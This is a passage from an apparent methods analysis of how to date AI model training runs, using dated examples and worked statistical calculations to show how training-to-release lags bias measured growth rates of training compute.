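There is evidence of the first two kinds for BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters trained by the BigScience research collaboration. According to Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022), the release announcement of 12 July, the final run lasted 117 days, from 11 March to 6 July. During the run, BigScience published a model card that linked to the training logs and gave a start time of 11:42 am Pacific time on 11 March and an estimated end date of 5 July, one day before the actual end. Estimates like this need checking against a later source because plans change. For example, BigScience decided during the run to train on 25 billion extra tokens, about 7% of the final total.

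Chip-hours provide another check. BLOOM used 1,082,990 of them on 384 chips, which is 2,820 hours per chip, or 117.5 days.

BLOOM's release lag was only six days because BigScience released it straight after pretraining, while still working on a version that would follow instructions. The formula that Cottier and colleagues use for undated models allows 60 days between training and publication. It would put the start of BLOOM's training in mid-January 2022, eight weeks too early.

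Logs are harder to interpret when a run does not go smoothly. Marin, an open project, links to separate records for each training phase of its 32-billion-parameter model, and the second phase is a restart. The project also compares the model with an earlier attempt at the cooldown, the closing phase of training. An analyst has to trace which phases led to the released weights, because an abandoned phase used chips without contributing to the model.

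A developer's own statement can be vague too. NVIDIA (2026) lists December 2025 to April 2026 as the "Model Dates" of Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model released on 4 June 2026, but gives a cutoff of May 2026 for its post-training data. Training cannot have ended in April if it used data from May, so either the label covers only part of the training or one of the dates is wrong.

NVIDIA's documentation for a smaller model, Nemotron 3 Super, is more informative because it includes two model cards. The card for the base model, the version before post-training, gives dates of December 2025 to January 2026. *Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B-BF16*, the card for the finished model, gives December 2025 to March 2026. These dates suggest that pretraining ended in January and post-training in March. However, the first card gives a pretraining data cutoff of December 2025, while the second gives June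 2025.

Executives' remarks mostly reach the public through the press. According to Enterprise DNA (2026), a vendor's page that relies on news reports, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told employees on 24 March 2026 that a model code-named Spud had completed pretraining. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) identifies the model, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) dates its release to 23 April. The vendor's page treats the day of Altman's message as the day pretraining ended, but that is only the latest possible date, since pretraining could have ended weeks earlier.

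According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for biological risks from 2 to 9 April. Axios reported that some Nvidia employees had also tried the model for several weeks before its release. SecureBio's testing began nine days after 24 March, which is very little time to turn a freshly pretrained model into a version worth testing. Pretraining probably ended well before 24 March, or the message from that day was about a later stage. In either case, the safe entry is "pretraining ended by 24 March 2026".

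Outside testing is less useful for dating most other models, because it starts shortly before launch. The longest well-documented lead that miclchen found among recent models was four weeks, for GPT-5, which METR first received on 10 July 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch. Testers' versions can also differ from the final one. OpenAI gave outside testers snapshots of GPT-4o from different stages of training, starting in early March 2024, and launched the model on 13 May. A usable version therefore existed in March, but training may not have been over. Miclchen's list may also contain errors, because an AI model did the research and miclchen only spot-checked and corrected the results.

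The date a cluster opened can show the earliest that training could have started. Alder's developer finished installing its 48,000 chips on 15 December 2024, so a run on all of them cannot have begun before then. But a developer may use part of a cluster earlier, or pretrain at one site and run reinforcement learning at another, so the date gives the earliest possible start only for a stage known to have used the whole cluster.

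A data cutoff can fall after a training stage starts, if the developer adds new data during the run, or well before it starts, as with GPT-4. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2025) gives a pretraining data cutoff of 25 June 2025, at least 68 days before the model's listed dates begin in September.

### Recording an interval

A dataset can reasonably give a single day for the end of BLOOM's training, but for most models nobody outside the developer knows the exact day. A better entry names the event being dated and has separate fields for the earliest possible date, the latest possible date and the evidence for each.

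Suppose Alder's developer never publishes its training dates. Outsiders know when the chips were installed and that pretraining took 120 days. They also have a recording of an executive telling a conference on 1 June 2025 that pretraining was over. The run must therefore have ended between 14 April, 120 days after installation, and 1 June. The midpoint of this interval is 8 May, a week before the true date of 15 May.

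The table applies the same method to real models.

| Model | Event | Earliest | Latest | Width | Evidence for the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | End of pretraining | 6 Jul 2022 | 6 Jul 2022 | Exact day | Release announcement |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | End of post-training | 28 Nov 2025 | 15 Dec 2025 | 17 days | Post-training data cutoff; date of the model's page |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | End of post-training | 1 Apr 2026 | 4 Jun 2026 | 64 days | Listed model dates; release |
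| Claude Fable 5.1 | End of post-training | 1 Jun 2026 | 1 Sep 2026 | 92 days | Knowledge cutoff; date of the system card |
| GPT-5.5 | End of pretraining | Unknown | 24 Mar 2026 | Open | Altman's message, secondhand |

The interval for Nemotron 3 Ultra covers both of NVIDIA's conflicting dates. An analyst who trusts the May cutoff could shorten the interval to 34 days by starting it on 1 May, but the entry should then mention the conflict.

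Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 was pretrained and then post-trained, but doesn't date either stage. It gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 without saying which stage the cutoff applies to. The end of all training can therefore safely be placed between the cutoff and the release, but pretraining, which may account for most of the compute, could have ended before June.

A chart needs one date per model, and the midpoint of the interval usually works, with half the width as the margin of error. Fable 5.1 would be plotted at 17 July 2026, give or take 46 days. If compute grows 5x per year, it grows by a factor of about 1.2 in 46 days. Sometimes another date is a better guess. For example, if a developer normally tests its models for a month after training, the last month of the interval is unlikely, and the analyst can choose an earlier date while keeping the same limits.

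Even an entry with only one limit can be useful. The GPT-5.5 entry shows that the model was released at least 30 days after pretraining ended.

### Working back to a start date

Developers disclose the length of a run more often than its first day, and subtracting the length from the end date gives the start. When both are uncertain, the limits are

earliest start = earliest end − longest length; latest start = latest end − shortest length.

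Given its known length of 120 days, Alder's training run started between 15 December 2024 and 1 February 2025. The true start date, 15 January, is near the middle of that range.

If the length is unknown, similar models can provide a range. Epoch AI lists run lengths for notable models published from 2010 to July 2025. Six of them used more than 10²⁵ FLOP:

| Model | Published | Run length in days |
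|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 100 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 104 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 92 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 89 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 90 |

The range is narrow, but it comes from only six models, and some of the figures are estimates. Smaller models vary far more. Meta trained LLaMA-65B in 21 days, while the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi took 180 days to train Falcon-180B. Training runs for notable models have also grown 1.2x longer per year since 2010, so the range may be too short for models trained in 2026.

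Assuming a run of 89 to 104 days would put Alder's start between 15 December 2024 and 4 March 2025. The interval grows from seven weeks to eleven but still contains the true date, even though Alder's run was longer than any of the six.

A run's start date is its end date minus the elapsed time, including interruptions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of how long it took to train a 32-billion-parameter open model. The first and largest part of pretraining took 9.5 days on 512 chips and then 35 days on 1,024, for a total of 44.5 days, including the time lost to crashes. An outsider who divided the total chip-hours by 1,024 chips would get just under 40 days and place the start almost five days too late.

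### Models without a single run

Many released models are older base models that were trained further. If the developer had already published the base, Epoch AI counts the base's compute but not its training time. Suppose two companies each pretrain a base model for 100 days and later fine-tune it for 20 days on the same number of chips, but only the first company published its base. Epoch AI would record the same training compute for both models, but a training time of 20 days for the first and 120 days for the second. Someone checking the first model's compute by multiplying its number of chips by its recorded training time would get about a sixth of the right answer.

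Reinforcement learning can also continue long after pretraining. The team behind Olmo 3 spent about 47 days on pretraining, including two short final stages, and 9 days on post-training. After releasing the model, the team continued the best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. Based on figures from Ettinger and colleagues, pretraining took about 43,000 chip-days and the extension 4,700. The extension lengthened training by more than a third but used only about 11% as much chip time as pretraining. The end of post-training is the right date for Olmo 3.1's abilities, but nearly all of its compute was used before the extension.

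One model can also have two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, states that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. A compute trend should include the model once, with one training date and one compute figure. Entering both names would give it twice the weight of any other model in the fit and an extra place in a top-10 list. The two names need separate release dates if access to them begins on different days.

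The version number does not show whether Anthropic pretrained a new model for 5.2. Version 5.2 came out 69 days after the system card for 5.1, a shorter gap than the length of any of the six large runs in Epoch's list. That would fit either further training of the same base model or a new pretraining run that began before 5.1 came out. An entry for 5.2 should leave the start of pretraining blank until there is better evidence.

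A single pretraining run can lead to several releases with different weights. The Olmo team made two versions from the same 32-billion-parameter base, one that reasons at length and another that answers directly. Each has its own post-training end date, but an analyst adding up the compute developers used in a year should count the base run once.

### Three ways to date a model trained in stages

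A hypothetical model, Birch, shows how much the choice of dating rule can matter. Its developer pretrains a base model in early 2025 and sets it aside for nine months. In March 2026 the developer continues pretraining on newer data, then runs two months of reinforcement learning and releases Birch on 31 July 2026.

| Stage | Dates | Midpoint | Compute in FLOP | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base pretraining | 1 Feb – 1 Jun 2025 | 2 Apr 2025 | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 75% |
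| Continued pretraining | 1 – 31 Mar 2026 | 16 Mar 2026 | 0.4 × 10²⁶ | 10% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 Apr – 31 May 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 0.6 × 10²⁶ | 15% |

An analyst can date Birch by its last stage, by its largest stage, or by an average of all three stages in which each counts in proportion to its compute:

compute-weighted date = sum of (stage compute × stage midpoint) / total compute.

The midpoints of the two later stages fall 348 and 394 days after the midpoint of base pretraining. The weighted date is therefore 0.10 × 348 + 0.15 × 394 ≈ 94 days after 2 April 2025, which is 5 July 2025. For a model trained in a single run at a steady speed, the formula gives the midpoint of the run.

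If the base model was exactly typical of the frontier, a trend of 5x per year passes through 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 2 April 2025. The next table compares Birch's total of 4.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP with that trend under each rule, using midpoints throughout. It also includes the release date for comparison.

| Rule | Birch's date | Trend at that date | Birch as a multiple of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest stage | 2 Apr 2025 | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 |
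| Compute-weighted average | 5 Jul 2025 | 4.5 × 10²⁶ | 0.88 |
| Last stage | 1 May 2026 | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | 0.23 |
| Release date | 31 Jul 2026 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 0.16 |

Depending on the dating rule, Birch is a little above the trend or has less than a quarter of the expected compute. The low figure correctly shows that Birch is small for a model finished in May 2026, but it is not evidence that its developer had fallen behind in 2025, when the developer did three quarters of the computing.

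Dating by the largest stage is simple and needs only a rough idea of how the compute was divided, but the date can jump when a different stage becomes the largest. If the reinforcement learning had used 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than base pretraining, Birch's date would move 13 months, from April 2025 to May 2026. The weighted date would move less than four months, to 28 October 2025.

The weighted date, 5 July 2025, falls on a day when the developer was not training Birch. It is suitable for analysing trends in compute use, but not for working out which chips the developer had or what the model could do.

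It also requires the compute of each stage, which developers seldom publish, but a rough share is often enough. With an older base and one block of later training, the formula reduces to

compute-weighted date = base midpoint + later share × time between the midpoints.

Birch's two later stages together have a share of 25% and come, on average, 376 days after the base. An outsider who knew only that the share was between 15% and 35% would get a date between late May and mid-August 2025. That two-and-a-half-month range is much shorter than the 13 months between the largest stage and the last.

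For Olmo 3.1, chip-days can be used in place of operations, although chips seldom run as efficiently in reinforcement learning as in pretraining. Counting from the start of pretraining, the average date of the chip-days is about day 30, while the last stage ended on day 77 or later.

For a compute trend, the weighted date is the best of the three rules if each stage's share of the compute is known even roughly. Otherwise, using the date of the largest stage is reasonable. Recording each stage's dates and compute separately lets later users apply a different rule without repeating the research.

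## How the choice of date changes the measured growth rate

Birch's date moves by more than a year depending on the rule. But a growth rate is the slope of a line fitted to many models, so one misdated model usually changes it little. The slope changes if the errors in the dates follow a pattern, or if they vary a lot compared with the length of the period charted. The worked examples below use invented trends in which compute grows exactly 5x per year by training end date, so their results are calculations, not measurements of real models.

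Call a model's training end date T, its release lag L and its release date R, all in years, so that R = T + L. Compute follows the true trend

log₁₀ C = a + b·T,

where b is 0.70 for growth of 5x per year. An analyst who has only release dates fits the same kind of line to R instead.

### Lags that stay constant or drift

If every model has the same lag, T is simply R − L, and the trend becomes

log₁₀ C = (a − b·L) + b·R.

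The slope is still b, so the analyst doesn't even need to know how long the lag is.

Now suppose the lag changes steadily, by d years per year. Then L = L₀ + d·T, where L₀ is the lag at the start, and R = L₀ + (1 + d)·T. Models that finished training one year apart come out 1 + d years apart. The slope against release date is therefore b / (1 + d), and

measured growth rate = g^(1 / (1 + d)).

Suppose the lag grows from 3 to 9 months over four years, so that d = 0.5 / 4 = 0.125. Compute grows by a factor of 5⁴ = 625 over the four years of training dates, but the releases span 4.5 years, so the measured rate is about 4.2x per year. If the lag shrinks from 9 to 3 months instead, the releases span 3.5 years and the measured rate is about 6.3x per year.

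The same six-month change matters more over a short period:

| Period covered by training end dates | Measured rate if lag grows from 3 to 9 months | Measured rate if lag shrinks from 9 to 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3.6x | 8.5x |
| 4 years | 4.2x | 6.3x |
| 10 years | 4.6x | 5.4x |

Epoch AI estimates growth of 5x per year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. A true rate of 5x would be measured as 4x if the lag grew by 1.9 months every year, or nearly a year in total since 2020. It would be measured as 6x if the lag shrank by 1.2 months every year, or about seven months in total. Because lags can't fall below zero, they could shrink that much only if they averaged more than seven months in 2020. Changes in the lag could explain part of the interval's width, but they would have to be large and persistent to move the estimate outside it.

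### Larger models that take longer to release

A lag can also drift without any developer becoming slower. If larger models need more testing, for example, the lag might depend on compute:

L = L₀ + k·log₁₀ C,

where k is the extra lag for each tenfold increase in compute. Because compute grows by b orders of magnitude per year, the typical lag grows by k·b years per year, which takes the place of d in the earlier formula. An extra 2.1 months per tenfold increase gives d = 0.125 and a measured growth rate of 4.2x, the same as when the lag grew from 3 to 9 months over four years.

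This result is exact only if every model lies on the trend line. Some models are much larger than others that finish training at the same time. If larger models also have a longer delay before release, they sit higher and further to the right on the chart, which makes the fitted line steeper. Suppose models typically lie a factor of three above or below the trend, and the delay still grows by 2.1 months per tenfold increase in compute. The measured rate over four years is then 4.4x instead of 4.2x. Over two years it is 5.2x, slightly above the true rate.

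Medical researchers have the same problem when errors in measuring people's exposure to something depend on whether they became ill. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* explains that errors that depend on the outcome can bias a result in either direction. So an analyst who knows only that large models take longer to release can't assume that the measured growth rate is too low.

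### Random lags flatten the line

Lags that vary at random, with no connection to date or size, cancel out in the average date but still lower the slope. Suppose two models finish training on one day and two more finish exactly two years later, with compute growing about 5x per year. In each pair, one model is released after 3 months and the other after 9. The release dates then span two and a half years, although compute grew for only two, and a least-squares line through the four points gives 4.5x per year.

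With many models, the earliest releases tend to be those with short lags and the latest tend to be those with long lags. The models at both ends of the chart are therefore further apart in release date than in training date, with no extra growth in compute between them. The resulting flattening is called attenuation. *Does Timing Matter?*, a paper on errors in time measurements by Sherlock, Boon and colleagues (2026), gives the standard formula for the share of the true slope that remains:

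share = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(L)).

Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. For training end dates spread evenly over W years, Var(T) = W² / 12, which is 0.333 when W is 2. If the lag has a standard deviation of three months, Var(L) = 0.25² = 0.0625. The fitted line has 0.333 / 0.396 = 84% of the true slope, so a true growth rate of 5x is measured as 5^0.84, or about 3.9x. Over ten years, the line has 99% of the true slope, and the measured rate is 4.9x.

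| Period covered | Lags vary by 1 month | Lags vary by 3 months | Lags vary by 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.4x | 2.5x | 1.5x |
| 2 years | 4.8x | 3.9x | 2.5x |
| 4 years | 5.0x | 4.7x | 3.9x |
| 6 years | 5.0x | 4.8x | 4.4x |
| 10 years | 5.0x | 4.9x | 4.8x |

The column headings give standard deviations. Variation in lags lowers the measured growth rate only slightly over the roughly six years of Epoch's frontier trend, unless the lags vary by many months. The effect is serious for claims about the last year or two, where a measured growth rate of 3.9x could easily be mistaken for a slowdown.

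Collecting more models from the same period narrows the confidence interval but does not reduce the bias. Sherlock and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets with random errors of this kind. The fitted slope was consistently too low, but the confidence intervals were not much wider than those from error-free data, so a user could be quite confident in a wrong answer. Resampling the models, as Epoch does to get its intervals, does not reveal the bias either, because every resample draws on the same late dates.

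Subtracting an average lag from every release date doesn't correct the slope either, because it shifts the whole line to the left but leaves the dates just as spread out. Subtracting 60 days, as Cottier and colleagues do, improves the dates of individual runs but not a slope fitted to them. An analyst who has a good estimate of how much lags vary can instead divide the fitted slope by the share. In the two-year example, a rate of 3.9x is a slope of 0.59, and dividing 0.59 by 0.84 gives the true slope of 0.70.

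Drift and random variation can occur together. If the lag drifts by d years per year and also varies around that drift, the formula becomes

share = (1 + d)·Var(T) / ((1 + d)²·Var(T) + Var(random part of L)).

Over four years, a lag that grows from 3 to 9 months lowers the measured growth rate to 4.2x, and random variation of three months lowers it further, to 4.0x. A lag that shrinks from 9 to 3 months raises the measured rate to 6.3x, but the same random variation partly offsets this and brings it down to 5.7x.

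### Why mid-year dates do less harm

Epoch's 1 July fill-in dates can be off by six months, but on average these errors do not flatten the trend line. Suppose models come out evenly through a year and are all dated 1 July. The January models then fall below the true trend line and the December models above it, but their average on the logarithmic scale is still on the line. If the same thing happens every year, the fitted line has the true slope.

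A release date is the training end date plus a random delay, so release dates are more spread out than training end dates. With mid-year dates, the true date is instead the recorded date plus a random error, which statisticians call Berkson error, so the recorded dates are less spread out than the true ones.

*Measurement error in time-series analysis* describes a medical example in which researchers gave people without radon measurements the average for their area. If the area averages are exact, this does not bias the slope. In simulations by Sherlock and colleagues, this kind of error, called Berkson error, also left the estimated slopes centred on the true value but made them less precise.

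The argument requires the year's models to have come out around 1 July on average, which isn't true of an incomplete final year. If someone downloads the database on 30 June, all of the current year's models came out in the first half, on average around 1 April. A fill-in date of 1 July is three months too late for them, and because they are at the end of the chart, they strongly affect the slope. The simplest solution is to leave out current-year models whose month is unknown, or look up their dates.

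Mid-year dates also approximate publication dates rather than training dates. Using them doesn't itself flatten the measured trend, but it doesn't remove any flattening caused by varying release lags.

### Start dates and longer training runs

Dating models by the start of training has an effect similar to that of a changing lag, but in the opposite direction. If D is the length of the run, the start date is T − D. Runs of constant length leave the slope unchanged. If runs become longer by d years per year, training starts are closer together than training ends, and

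growth rate by start date = g^(1 / (1 − d)).

If training runs lengthen from 30 to 115 days over four years, their duration increases by 0.058 years per year. Compute growth of 5x per year measured by end date then becomes about 5.5x per year measured by start date. Dating each run by its midpoint gives 5.2x.

Those run lengths correspond to growth of 1.4x per year, the rate Epoch AI found for frontier language models since 2020. Epoch AI fitted a line to the run lengths of 38 models, each among the five largest by compute when it was published, and got a 90% confidence interval of 1.3x to 1.5x. This fit also uses publication dates. If release lags had grown from 3 to 9 months over four years, run lengths would have grown by 1.46x per year when dated by training end, which is still inside the interval.

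In a separate breakdown by Epoch AI, starting in 2018, the number of chips grew 1.7x per year, training time 1.5x and the speed of each chip 1.4x. By this measure, longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute. The results were similar for the 5, 10 or 15 largest models and for starting years from 2017 to 2019.

If training runs lengthen by a constant factor each year, the number of days added rises each year. In the invented example, runs become 12 days longer in the first year and 33 days longer in the fourth. Compute growth would therefore appear to accelerate on a chart by start date, from 5.3x in the first year to 5.9x in the last, but would not accelerate on a chart by end date.

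Run length has not grown steadily for the very largest models. According to Epoch AI, GPT-3 trained for 15 days, Google's PaLM of April 2022 for 64 and GPT-4 for 95. If run length had grown 1.4x per year from GPT-4 onwards, a typical run would have reached about 180 days by February 2025, but Grok 3, published that month, trained for 90. If these few models are typical, the choice between start and end dates mattered up to GPT-4 and has mattered little since. True growth of 5x per year by end date would appear as 5.7x by start date between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and as about 5x afterwards, which could look like a slowdown in 2023.

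By contrast, *AI Sovereignty* (2026) reports that median training time rose from 347 hours for notable models of 2023 to 1,572 hours for those of 2025. But that sample mixes models of very different sizes, and 1,572 hours is only 66 days. Smaller projects may have been catching up with run lengths that the largest had already reached.

### How long a run can sensibly last

Run lengths probably can't keep growing at 1.4x per year for long. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, consider a developer that has to finish a model by a fixed deadline. Starting earlier gives the chips more time to run. Starting later allows the developer to buy better chips, because the computing power a dollar buys keeps growing. If that power grows at a continuous rate h per year, the compute per dollar from a run of length D that ends at the deadline is proportional to

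D × e^(−h·D).

The first factor is the running time, and the second is the penalty for buying chips earlier. The product is largest when

D = 1 / h.

Any other improvement that a developer has to lock in at the start adds to the rate, h. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues estimated h at 0.28 for chips alone, which limits a run to about three and a half years. Better training algorithms added 0.54 and shortened the limit to 1.2 years. Rising budgets added another 1.03 and shortened it to 6.5 months.

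The last step assumes that a developer can't add chips once training has begun. If it can, it has no reason to wait for a bigger budget, since it can spend new money during the run. A May 2026 revision of the analysis gives 10.2 months for that case.

Epoch's more recent estimate leaves out budgets for the same reason. It puts algorithmic progress at 3x per year and improvement in chip performance per dollar at 1.35x, so the limit is

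1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months.

Together, the two improvements make a given budget about 12% more effective each month. If the deadline is fixed, delaying a 12-month run by a month shortens it by a twelfth (8%), so the delay is worthwhile. The same delay shortens a 4-month run by a quarter, which outweighs the gain.

The 90% confidence interval for the limit is 6.1 to 14.2 months, and algorithmic progress is the biggest source of uncertainty. The limit would be 12 months if algorithms improved 2x per year, and under 6 months if they improved 6x per year. Chip improvement matters less. Epoch AI now estimates that chips have improved 1.49x per year since 2023, which would shorten the limit from 8.6 to 8.0 months.

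The smooth formula is a simplification because new generations of chips arrive in steps. Postponing a run by a few weeks will often bring no better hardware, but Epoch does not expect this to change its conclusions substantially. Another objection is that developers don't have fixed deadlines. Sevilla and colleagues reply that the largest model in any given quarter will come from whichever developer happened to start at close to the best time.

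The case for limiting training runs to about nine months is reasonable, but some runs have been longer. OpenAI Five, a game-playing system published in 2019, trained for 296 days, or almost ten months. Developers that rent chips have a reason to stay well below the limit, because they can wait for better hardware and then rent more of it for a shorter time.

If Epoch's trend continued, frontier runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If run lengths then stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute growth by end date would fall from 5x to 5 / 1.4 ≈ 3.6x per year. Growth by start date would fall from 8.3x to 3.6x per year, because just before the limit, runs of 8.6 months growing at 1.4x per year would be lengthening by 0.24 years per year. Developers could avoid the slowdown by using more chips, and run lengths have been flat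 since GPT-4, so the largest runs may not reach the limit by 2027.

### A change in lag that looks like a break in trend

A one-time change in the release lag can look like a sudden change in growth. The table lists seven hypothetical models that finish training six months apart, each with 2.2 times the compute of the one before. From the fifth model on, the developers add six months of safety testing before release.

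| Model | Training ends | Lag | Release | Compute (first model = 1) | Growth rate since previous release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jan 2023 | 3 months | Apr 2023 | 1 | – |
| 2 | Jul 2023 | 3 months | Oct 2023 | 2.2 | 5x |
| 3 | Jan 2024 | 3 months | Apr 2024 | 5 | 5x |
| 4 | Jul 2024 | 3 months | Oct 2024 | 11 | 5x |
| 5 | Jan 2025 | 9 months | Oct 2025 | 25 | 2.2x |
| 6 | Jul 2025 | 9 months | Apr 2026 | 56 | 5x |
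| 7 | Jan 2026 | 9 months | Oct 2026 | 125 | 5x |

Growth appears to drop to 2.2x for a year and then recover. A single line through all seven models gives 3.7x. If an analyst suspected a break in April 2026 and fitted a new line to the fourth to sixth models, growth would appear to fall from 5x to 2.8x. Adding the seventh model would raise the second figure to 3.3x. Starting the new line at the fifth model instead would give 5x, and so no change in growth.

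If the lag shrank from 9 months to 3 between the fourth and fifth models, the two would come out at the same time, with a 2.2-fold difference in compute. The chart would show a sudden jump, and a single line fitted through all seven models would give a growth rate of 7.4x per year.

A one-time change in release lag shifts the trend line without changing its slope, so a lasting change in slope needs another explanation, such as a lag that keeps drifting. The same check applies to claims that AI capabilities are improving faster, which also tend to use release dates. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight types of curve on four measures of capability. On three of the measures, the best fit was one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and another for all other models. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and a trend two to three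 times as steep. Shorter release lags could have produced some of the jump, but not the lasting difference in slope.

Epoch repeated the analysis with the data prepared in four ways, partly because more frequent releases can look like faster progress. All four rely on the timing of releases, so their agreement does not rule out an effect from changes in the lag between training and release.

Even a real break in the trend appears late on a chart of release dates. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* places an acceleration in April 2024. If models are released 3 to 9 months after training ends, those released that month would have finished training between July 2023 and January 2024.

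One can also calculate how far lags would have to shrink to explain an apparent acceleration:

required fall in lag = time the gain would have taken at the old rate − time between the releases.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models choose experiments in AI research by comparing the compute they need with what human experts need for the same result. This measure doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months afterwards. A change in release lags is not a plausible explanation for this break. Ten months of progress at the new rate equals almost 47 months at the old one, so lags would have had to shrink by about three years to account for the difference. Even with a doubling time of 5.0 months, the slow end of the 95% confidence interval, they would have had to shrink by 18 months.

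The evidence is much weaker when it rests on two releases. *Over eight months of progress in two* discusses Anthropic's estimates of how its models' scores have grown on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. If the break in the trend comes at Claude Opus 4.5, growth becomes 1.9 times as fast, but if it comes at Opus 4.6, growth becomes 4.3 times as fast. The score rose by about 8 points in the two months between the releases of Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, which would have taken six months at the earlier rate. If the gap between training end and release was four months longer for Opus 4.6 than for Mythos Preview, the two models would be on the same trend by training end date.

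## Announcement timing: well-documented models dated several ways

The length of real lags matters because a difference of a few months between two lags can create or erase an acceleration. For most models, only the developer knows the lag. The table covers eight models for which at least two of the main dates are well supported. The last column converts each lag into the equivalent growth in compute, assuming a trend of 5x per year.

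| Model | Training end | Announcement | Public release | Lag | Equivalent factor in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 9–31 Dec 2020 (pretraining) | Dec 2021 | None | 11–13 months, to the paper | 4–6 |
| BLOOM | 6 Jul 2022 (pretraining) | During training | 12 Jul 2022 | 6 days | 1.03 |
| GPT-4 | Aug 2022 (probably pretraining) | 14 Mar 2023 | 14 Mar 2023 | About 7 months | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Late Jan – late Apr 2024 (stage unclear) | Jun 2024 | Jun 2024 | 2–5 months | 1.3–2.0 |
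| DeepSeek-V3 | Nov – Dec 2024 | Dec 2024 | Dec 2024 | Under 2 months | Under 1.3 |
| o3 | Unknown | 20 Dec 2024 | 16 Apr 2025 | Unknown | – |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 28 Nov – 15 Dec 2025 (post-training) | 15 Dec 2025 | 15 Dec 2025 | At most 17 days | Under 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | By 24 Mar 2026 (pretraining) | 23 Apr 2026 | 23 Apr 2026 | At least 30 days | At least 1.1 |

The lags seem to get shorter over time, but eight models from six developers are too few to establish a trend. The lags also aren't all measured between the same events. Some start at the end of pretraining and others at the end of post-training, and Gopher's ends with the publication of a paper. OpenAI is the only developer with a known lag for one model, GPT-4, and a minimum for another, GPT-5.5. That minimum is a month, so GPT-5.5's lag could have been much shorter than GPT-4's or just as long.

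An announcement can also come before training ends. BigScience published BLOOM's model card during the run, and OpenAI showed results from o3 four months before releasing a different version of it. A dataset that accepts announcement dates could assign such a model a date earlier than the day its developer finished it.

### What "finished training" meant for GPT-4

The August date for GPT-4 comes from the system card in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which states that the model "finished training in August of 2022". The card does not specify which stage of training finished. Taken literally, the phrase would include fine-tuning, but several details in the report suggest that it refers to pretraining.

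In the same sentence, OpenAI writes that it had been "iteratively improving the model" since August. It began recruiting outside experts that month, let them test early versions, and used data from their work to train GPT-4 to refuse dangerous requests. Part of the reward signal in reinforcement learning came from classifiers built on GPT-4, so a working GPT-4 had to exist before that training could start. OpenAI also used data from ChatGPT, which it launched in November 2022, to reduce the number of false statements GPT-4 made. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) is consistent with this order of events. It mentions six months of repeated training to make GPT-4 respond more safely, and six months before the release is mid-September.

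GPT-4's pretraining most likely ended in August 2022, perhaps along with a first round of fine-tuning. Post-training ended between late November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 March 2023, when OpenAI ran adversarial tests on the launch version of GPT-4. The November limit is weaker because OpenAI may have used ChatGPT data from before ChatGPT's release. OpenAI therefore released GPT-4 about seven months after pretraining ended and between four days and three and a half months after post-training ended.

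August is the better date for GPT-4 in a compute trend. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei writes that the models developers were scaling up from 2020 to 2023 were pretrained models "with a tiny bit of other training on top". If that was true of GPT-4, nearly all of its training operations were complete by the end of August.

The right date for a capability trend depends on the skill. OpenAI found that the pretrained GPT-4 and the version after reinforcement learning did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions, so the model's exam skills date from August. But the later version did much better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, so that improvement dates from the months before release.

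### A year between Gopher's training and its paper

DeepMind's Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, has the longest delay in the table. In the model card in *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) date Gopher to December 2020, a year before the paper came out. They report in an appendix that they trained it for 920 hours in November and December 2020.

Together, these statements date the run to within about three weeks. An uninterrupted run of 920 hours takes 38 days, so to fit inside the two months it must have started by 22 November and ended between 9 and 31 December. DeepMind collected the web pages that made up almost half of what Gopher was trained on during November, so the run is unlikely to have started on the first of that month and probably ended in the second half of December.

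Gopher's total compute barely grew in the year that followed. Rae and colleagues tested the model on 152 tasks, but these evaluations used only 4.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1% of the 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP used for training. A chart by publication date would still place Gopher about a year too late, by which time a trend growing 5x per year would be five times higher.

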